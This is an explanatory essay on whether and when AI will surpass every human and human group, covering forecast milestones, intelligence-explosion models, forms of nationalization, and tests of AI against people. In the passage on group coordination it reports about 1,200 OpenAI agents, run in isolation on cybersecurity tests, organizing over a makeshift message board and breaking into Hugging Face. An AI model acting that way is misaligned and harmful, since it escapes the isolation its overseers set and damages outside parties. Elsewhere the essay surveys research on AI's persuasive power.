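# Will AI become more capable than any human or group of humans, when, and what the answer means for nationalization

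## What the assumption says and what the words mean

Nationalizing artificial intelligence (AI) means bringing AI companies, or the work of building the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, under government ownership or direct control. Some arguments for doing so rest on the assumption that AI will keep improving until no person or organization of people can match it. The strength of those arguments depends partly on whether and when this happens.

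The Liberty Pear's *Nationalize AI* is a series of blog essays that began in December 2024. Its main assumption is that AI is powerful and will continue to accelerate, and that at some point there will be AI "more intelligent and capable than any human or group of humans". The assumption includes no date, although the author elsewhere guesses at a "likely relatively short timeline". The series then argues for nationalization based on labor, corporate power, the inefficiency of private AI, and AI superiority.

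The opening essay is a blog post with no special authority, and it gives no evidence for the assumption. But the assumption is common, and people who hold something close to it draw quite different conclusions. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments cap computing power so that nobody builds such systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage.

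### Four claims in one sentence

The premise packs together four claims that could be true or false separately:

- Progress continues. New AI systems keep doing things that older ones could not.
- Progress accelerates. The amount of improvement per year itself grows.
- AI passes every individual. At each task, some AI does better than the best person.
- AI passes every group. AI does better than a company, a scientific field or a government agency working as a whole.

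Continued progress does not guarantee that AI will surpass anyone. A system that closes half the remaining distance to some ceiling each year improves forever but never passes the ceiling, so whether it surpasses humans depends on how high the ceiling is.

Acceleration means that progress is getting faster, not just continuing. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an investigation inside the AI company Anthropic by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk. METR's best guess was that Anthropic now improves its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is evidence of acceleration. The premise sets no date, so it does not depend on acceleration. Steady progress would also reach any fixed level eventually, if nothing stopped it and no limit on AI's abilities kept it below that level. Acceleration would bring the date forward and make the question more urgent.

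An AI can be better than every member of a group and still be less capable than the group. This step from individuals to groups is the easiest one to miss. Suppose a national medicines agency employs ten thousand chemists, statisticians, lawyers and factory inspectors, and an AI does every desk task a little better than the agency's best person, but no faster. If the available chips can run only a thousand copies of the AI, the agency would still process more applications in a year. The agency also has the legal power to refuse a license and inspectors who can walk into a factory, neither of which comes from skill at desk work.

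AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) allows for this gap in its test for "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the system must be able to automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to automate them all at once, because there may not be enough computing power to run the copies, but it must be able to automate any tenth of them using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. An AI could therefore pass the test and still be too scarce to replace the workforce. More chips would narrow the gap, which fits the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that national power will depend on both how capable AI systems are and how many chips a country has to run them.

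Some writers assert the group claim outright. Aguirre expects that superintelligent systems could form groups larger and more effective than human ones, and so supplant companies and nations as well as individuals. Others only imply the claim. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that the company often calls this capability level a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A prize winner is one person, so the comparison to a country assumes many copies of the AI that work well together.

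The Liberty Pear also does not specify whether the human group may use AI itself. A company whose staff all work with last year's AI is much harder to outperform than the same staff without it.

### The milestones forecasters use

Forecasters mostly work with narrower milestones, which they can define precisely enough to debate. Several come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of these, the "automated coder", as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would rather lose its human software engineers than write code without AI.

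The definition of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) extends that choice from coding to all AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold roughly where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A SAR differs from an automated coder mainly in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them.

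Other milestones cover work in general. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts and of forecasters with strong track records, asks about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI by both a level of skill and a limit on cost. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) tells respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive years before most employers use it.

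The highest level is superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project quantifies "vastly" by requiring the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

| Milestone | Definition | What the AI has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | One company's programmers |
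| SAR (Lifland and colleagues) | An AI company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI | A team of the world's best AI researchers |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | A very good individual in each occupation |
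| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The best individuals in each field |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Human workers at every task |
| Superintelligence (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | Humans, by a wide margin |
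| The premise (The Liberty Pear) | More intelligent and capable than any human or group of humans | Every individual and every organization |

This order is approximate. A SAR must meet a higher standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, but only in one line of work. HLMI is the hardest to place. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* interprets "every task" as seemingly including robotics. If so, a system that cannot lay bricks is not HLMI, though it may already count as superintelligent.

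Only the two narrowest milestones, automated coder and SAR, compare AI with a team. AI could therefore surpass a group in one field while individuals in other fields are still ahead of it, and the four claims need not come true in the order listed. None of the broad milestones requires AI to outperform an organization, so even if superintelligence were certain, the last part of the premise would need a separate argument.

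The same label can also mean different things. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" in its charts to mean TED-AI, a higher bar than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI covers only cognitive tasks. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post describes its AGI question in terms of "top human performance", while the main text sets the bar at the 90th percentile.

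### What a forecast date means

A "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. In a November 2026 post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several questions that people conflate when they use the word, including how long it will be until a system with certain capabilities exists, until it has some effect in the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two people who give different years may be answering different questions.

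The wording of a question also affects forecasts, sometimes greatly. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the newest AI Impacts survey, respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2042, but gave the automation of all occupations an even chance only by 2098. Taken literally, machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. Some of the 56-year gap must therefore come from how the survey worded the questions, though the researchers who ran the survey say they do not know why the gap is so large.

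Different definitions don't fully explain every disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give 2050 for AGI as the institute defines it, while Lifland and colleagues see a 35–65% chance of TED-AI, a more demanding milestone, before 2028. The institute's cost limit and its requirement of commercial availability might explain a few years of that difference, but hardly twenty.

A careful timeline is a spread of probability over years. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys give pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps take judgment. The median is the year by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. It is easy to confuse with the single most likely year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues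 (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is later because a milestone can arrive only a few years before the most likely year but many decades after it.

A conditional forecast holds only if something else is true. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is one. The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, most of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert answered 80%. The date question then assumed that this happens, and the answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a chance of about 40% that AGI arrives by 2050. To reach an even chance overall, the conditional figure has to climb to 62.5%, which puts the unconditional median somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This treats the panel's medians as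 if they were one person's beliefs, so it is only approximate.)

Other conditions are stated briefly and are easy to miss. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports an earlier AI Impacts survey, gives its HLMI dates on the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This matters for nationalization because a government that seized the leading laboratories or banned their work might cause such a slowdown, and neither forecast gives a date for that case.

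### Forms of nationalization

"Nationalization" is as loosely defined as "AGI". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in 2026, treats the seizure of a company as the most extreme point on a continuum. At the least extreme point, the government only sees what companies are doing, through reporting rules and tests of their models. Further along, companies need its permission for some releases, and then their work becomes entangled with that of defense and intelligence agencies. Four forms recur in the debate, and they differ in how much a government can decide.

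An equity stake gives the least control. The government becomes a shareholder, receives part of the profits and may get a vote, but managers still decide what to build and release. The Cairo Review cites the Trump administration's stake in the chipmaker Intel and Trump's interest, in June 2026, in public stakes in the leading AI laboratories.

Under a compelled contract, a company stays privately owned but has to serve the state on the state's terms. The usual American instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to put government orders first. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the act more mildly, to make developers hand over safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The act might be used more forcefully in a dispute like the one in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass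 domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly pushed back. A compelled contract could override such a refusal without the government owning any shares in the company.

Consolidation goes much further. The state merges the existing laboratories into one project and runs it. The Liberty Pear proposes merging the private laboratories into a federal AI laboratory whose goals Congress would write into law. The laboratory would have more transparency and oversight than any existing program.

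The strongest form of nationalization is a ban on private frontier development. Consolidation alone would leave anyone free to found a new company, which a ban would prevent. The Liberty Pear proposes outlawing private AI research, or the ownership of more than a certain number of specialized chips, or both, and forbidding citizens to work on AI in other countries. It cites as precedent nuclear weapons, which no private company may develop. It also proposes payments to citizens, especially those who lose their jobs to AI, though a government could make such payments without nationalizing anything.

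The Cairo Review argues that the United States has already begun "soft nationalization", in which government control grows step by step while the companies stay private, and that an outright takeover remains an option in a crisis. It cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, and interprets the phrase as early contingency planning.

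## Theoretical arguments that AI will pass human groups, and the objections

The best-known argument that AI will surpass humans comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

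Good compares the machine with one person at a time, but the leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, and a machine could outdo each of them individually without outdoing them as a team. So Good's argument already depends on a machine, or many copies of one, outperforming a group.

"Unquestionably" is also too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that an explosion might not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the work runs short of something AI cannot supply.

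The philosopher David Chalmers later split the argument into premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues as follows:

- There will be AI, meaning machines at least as intelligent as humans.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+, meaning machines more intelligent than any human.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++, meaning machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

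Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. A government ban on frontier development would count.

As Prinz (2013) summarizes it, the first premise assumes that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually emulate it. The second requires that people build the first AI with a method they can improve further. People already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers remarks that better sex would not make the children geniuses. Machine learning, which companies use to build AI today, is more promising because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

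The third premise is harder to support. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, notes that it relies on a "proportionality thesis" that a more intelligent system must be proportionately better at designing its successor. But being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, warns that each generation might improve by only half as much as the last, in which case capability would never pass a fixed limit, even with endless generations.

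### From individuals to groups

Chalmers, like Good, compares machines with individual people. Bostrom's book also covers groups. It distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom counts companies and academic communities as cognitive systems, so a collective superintelligence surpasses human groups by definition. He also argues that any one of the three could eventually build the other two.

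An AI that is only as good as an expert might become a collective superintelligence, because developers can copy software, run it faster and let the copies exchange information very easily.

Copying an AI could produce a very large workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate its size from tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. That implies a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than any AI company employs. But the estimate assumes that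 an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and it doesn't account for how well the copies would work together.

Ten workers rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, contrasts hiring ten people with putting one researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. The researcher in the bubble doesn't have to hold meetings or divide up the work. Speed is therefore a better way to overtake a group than numbers, at least for work whose steps must be done in order.

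Running an AI faster or in more copies can't always make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that standard economic models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. These models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If a project includes steps that no copy of an AI can do, a million copies will get stuck at the same place as one.

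Some evidence suggests that AI agents can coordinate without much help. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents organized themselves over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had set the agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. However, breaking into a company is a much narrower task than running one.

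Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots. If each reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw one time in ten, three reviewers who err independently will all miss it one time in a thousand, but three identical copies may all miss it one time in ten. Human colleagues share blind spots too, though probably fewer, because their training and careers differ.

### A model of the feedback loop

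How fast AI could get from expert level to far beyond it depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to achieve. Economists study this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technological progress in general. If S is the quality of AI software, its growth rate g is

g = c · L^λ · S^(−β)

Here L is the amount of research labor and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to extra labor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a "stepping-on-toes effect" that keeps λ at or below 1. Twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) represents a "fishing-out effect", in which each improvement takes more work as the software gets better.

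As long as humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does the research, better software also increases L, for example because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. If L is proportional to S, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

The table shows three cases with β = 1, in which the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

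| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | Just under 3 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | About 15 years |

With λ = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than four years. No real process can do that, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it. The equation must stop being accurate before then, although it could hold across a very large range of capabilities first.

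With λ = 0.7, S grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling, so there is no explosion. AI could still pass human groups this way, unless something outside the equation imposes a ceiling.

The model leaves out the time it takes to go around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. He shows that growth can shoot up to infinity only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training runs limit how short it can get, since they can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the λ = 1.2 case, the doubling time falls to three months after only five doublings. From then on, progress could keep accelerating only if each training run delivered a bigger improvement, or if developers shortened the runs or did without them, for example by continuing to improve the same model after its main training.

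It is also unclear what S should measure. Many versions of the model use efficiency, the amount of work an AI does per unit of computing power. Ord observes that these versions describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of workers grows but their quality stays the same. That would be enough to overtake human groups at work that depends on the number of workers, but not at work that needs a researcher as talented as Alec Radford.

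### Computing power for experiments

Researchers also have to test their ideas, which in AI takes computing power. If AI multiplies the research labor but the number of chips stays fixed, each researcher has fewer chips for experiments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, show this effect with a model of technological research in general. They model research effort as C^γ · P^(1−γ), where C is cognitive labor and P is physical inputs. Labor makes up about 70% of spending on research and development, so they set γ at 0.7. If P is the supply of computing power for experiments and cannot grow, only C responds to better software, and the effective exponent on AI labor falls from λ to γ · λ. In the accelerating case above, it falls from 1.2 to 0.84. That is less than β = 1, so progress slows instead of accelerating, with each doubling taking about 1.12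 times as long as the last. For AI research, Cotra gives labor and computing power equal weight, which lowers the exponent from 1.2 to 0.6.

This formula assumes that extra labor can always make up for some of the missing chips, which is an open question. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labor and computing power replace each other easily. Their other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, and it finds that labor and computing power hardly replace each other at all. If the second model is right, extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

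More efficient software doesn't remove this second kind of bottleneck. It reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but it also allows bigger training runs on the same chips, and the experiments then have to grow to match. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments and may get better at it.

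### Estimates of the ratio

The loop accelerates only if the ratio λ/β is above 1. Tadepalli compares a new estimate of the ratio with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Eth and Davidson.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
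| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. For language models, the most relevant field, the whole range is above 1. But computing power grew very fast in the years the data cover, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress such studies credit to researchers may have come from extra chips. The estimates also measure labor crudely, since Ho and Whitfill count the people who published papers in a field. The true ratio could also be higher than estimated, because most studies leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

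Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If these central estimates are right, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months. This calculation assumes that AI already does all the research and that nothing else holds it back. Its λ is also well above the limit of 1 that Ord and Tadepalli set, which may be another sign that some of the progress attributed to researchers in the data came from chips.

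Tadepalli replaces the single measure S with two measures, efficiency and the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion to occur. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, while growth in the share of tasks alone means a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, and the model excludes shortages of computing power for experiments. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust.

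Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's AI speeds up research enough to sustain the loop without more human staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks. They roughly estimate that the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. That is about 9% per point, compounded, and they think the engineers probably overestimated. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach 15% per point. They conclude that the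 loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

That conclusion is provisional. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also came out before METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That doubling doesn't by itself contradict the paper, since the loop may still depend on a growing supply of chips.

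Even a self-sustaining loop might improve AI much more at some kinds of work than at others. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving as much at messier work. AI might therefore surpass the research staff of an AI company well before it surpasses a hospital or a ministry. The loop might also produce only a short burst of progress, because if AI speeds up one part of training and not another, the neglected part soon accounts for nearly all the cost. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples but so far reach only the low-hanging fruit.

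### The critics

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the growth assumptions behind the argument that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that such rapid growth over a long period is an extraordinary claim, so those who make it bear the burden of proof. Experience suggests that growth will slow instead, because good ideas usually get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and other economists found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad concludes that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has answered the skeptic's objections.

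The feedback model partly answers Thorstad's objection, because it already includes diminishing returns, as β, and shows that a fast-growing AI workforce can outweigh them. Chip research never had a workforce that grew in proportion to its own results. But the ratio could easily be above or below 1, so the model does not meet Thorstad's burden of proof, and his doubts about an explosion still stand. Those doubts weaken the premise of *Nationalize AI* less, because that premise requires neither rapid growth nor a lead of orders of magnitude.

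Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the industry is on the wrong path. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. In his view, this doesn't give them a working model of the physical world or the ability to plan, and their mistakes accumulate as their answers get longer. If an AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making an error at each step and never corrects its errors, it will complete a thousand steps correctly only 37% of the time.

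The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't set a fixed limit. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps an AI can manage at the same rate of success, and an AI that notices its mistakes can do better. AI can now complete much longer tasks than before. In AI research, their length has grown from seconds in 2023 to hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers have also moved beyond training models only to predict text. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from whether their own attempts succeed. This progress counts against the strongest version of LeCun's objection, though it is weak evidence about physical work. LeCun expects machines with a different design to surpass humans eventually, so he disagrees with the premise's defenders mainly about the method and the date.

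François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, argues in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that a mind can only do as much as its body, surroundings and culture allow. He says that most human ability lies in civilization's books, tools and institutions, and that very clever people rarely achieve things in proportion to their cleverness. He thinks a better artificial brain would run into the same limits. He adds that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet it needs ever more effort to advance at a steady pace.

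Chollet's objection is a serious problem for Good's picture of one machine that designs the next, but less of a problem for a large population of AI systems. These systems learn from civilization's written record, use its tools and can share what they find, so they may benefit from the same things that make human groups powerful. AI research also happens mostly on computers, so AI systems can try a change and see the result quickly. The objection is much stronger in fields such as medicine, where progress depends on patients and laboratories.

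In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the point from research to society. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products that use them and from adoption, which can happen only as fast as people and institutions change. They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment, and argue that humans owe their power more to technology than to their brains. They therefore prefer resilience to drastic controls on AI.

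Evidence on adoption supports them so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Chan and colleagues also accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the effects of even superhuman AI. But an AI company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere would not stop the feedback loop within the company. AI could then become more capable than human organizations years before it replaced them.

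Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that as well, at least for some tasks. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that the outcomes are too uncertain for extra intelligence to help much. They make a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions by giving AI and people the same tasks.

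## Tests of AI against individuals, teams and crowds

In 2026, researchers compared AI with skilled people at forecasting and persuasion, the two tasks in Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions. AI was clearly more persuasive, at least in text chats between strangers. In forecasting, it roughly matched a team of professionals.

### Persuasion against individuals

The largest persuasion study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. In its four experiments, an AI or a human tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a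 person. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

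The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching. They practiced against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier chats. Their results improved by about one point, which could be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI won mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut its factual claims per chat from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

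Speed is a real advantage, the same one Bostrom's speed superintelligence would have. But Hackenburg and colleagues put one person in each chat and disabled pasting, so their experiment doesn't show how the AI would do against a group. Five debaters sharing one account, with prepared text to paste in, might also manage 300 words at a time.

The fourth experiment comes closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because it asked people to give up money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years, increased donations by about 7 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21 pence. But giving away part of a small bonus is hardly acting against one's own interests, so most of the prediction remains untested.

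The effects also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again. Five to ten months after the chats about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The fundraising chats no longer had a detectable effect on new donations.

### Forecasting against a team and a crowd

Metaculus (2026), an online forecasting platform, runs a continuing test called FutureEval that directly compares a team of AI systems with a team of its own professional forecasters. The questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so an AI can't have seen the answers in its training data.

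In the summer 2026 round, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Scores vary a lot from question to question, so either team could still be modestly better than the summer result suggests.

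The best individual forecasters were still human. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the previous season.

A bigger AI team, made up of all 274 bots, did worse, scoring 12 points per question below the professionals. The bots were different from one another and uneven in quality, so the result is weak evidence of how a thousand copies of one excellent model would perform. But it fits Tadepalli's point that more weak workers can't always replace strong ones.

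The Metaculus Cup is an open forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants and a horizon of about four months. On September 5, 2026, an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang developed the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

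The win is weaker evidence about crowds than it sounds. Liang's bot outscored each entrant separately, but a crowd is strongest when its forecasts are combined, because individual errors partly cancel out. The entrants also weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the placings are volatile. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that the AI company Preseen, which he works with, came third in the spring cup. It missed the top five in the summer.

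Other evidence suggests that AI has caught up with humans but not passed them. According to de Neufville, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, but the gap shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year, so the prediction may not hold for much longer.

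Even when AI forecasts are only as good as human ones, they are far cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from top human forecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from a startup's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. An organization could therefore request thousands of forecasts that it would never have paid people to make.

However, many of the forecasts that organizations need are conditional. A ministry wants to know how crime will change if it cuts police funding, as well as how much crime there will be next year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best humans.

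### Research with and without a clear score

Research is the AI skill that matters most for the feedback loop described above, and AI's results on research tests depend heavily on whether a computer can score the work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents fix ten known faults in small language models, such as giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

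Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had one attempt each and never saw a score. The AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good that method is.

The scoring rule made it even harder to succeed in a single attempt. On each of three to five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues measured how far a method moved the model from its untrained score toward a perfect score, as a share of that gap. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average is 60%. An agent that gets a zero can find the weak benchmark and work on it, but a researcher with one attempt can't. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero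 without harming the model's general abilities.

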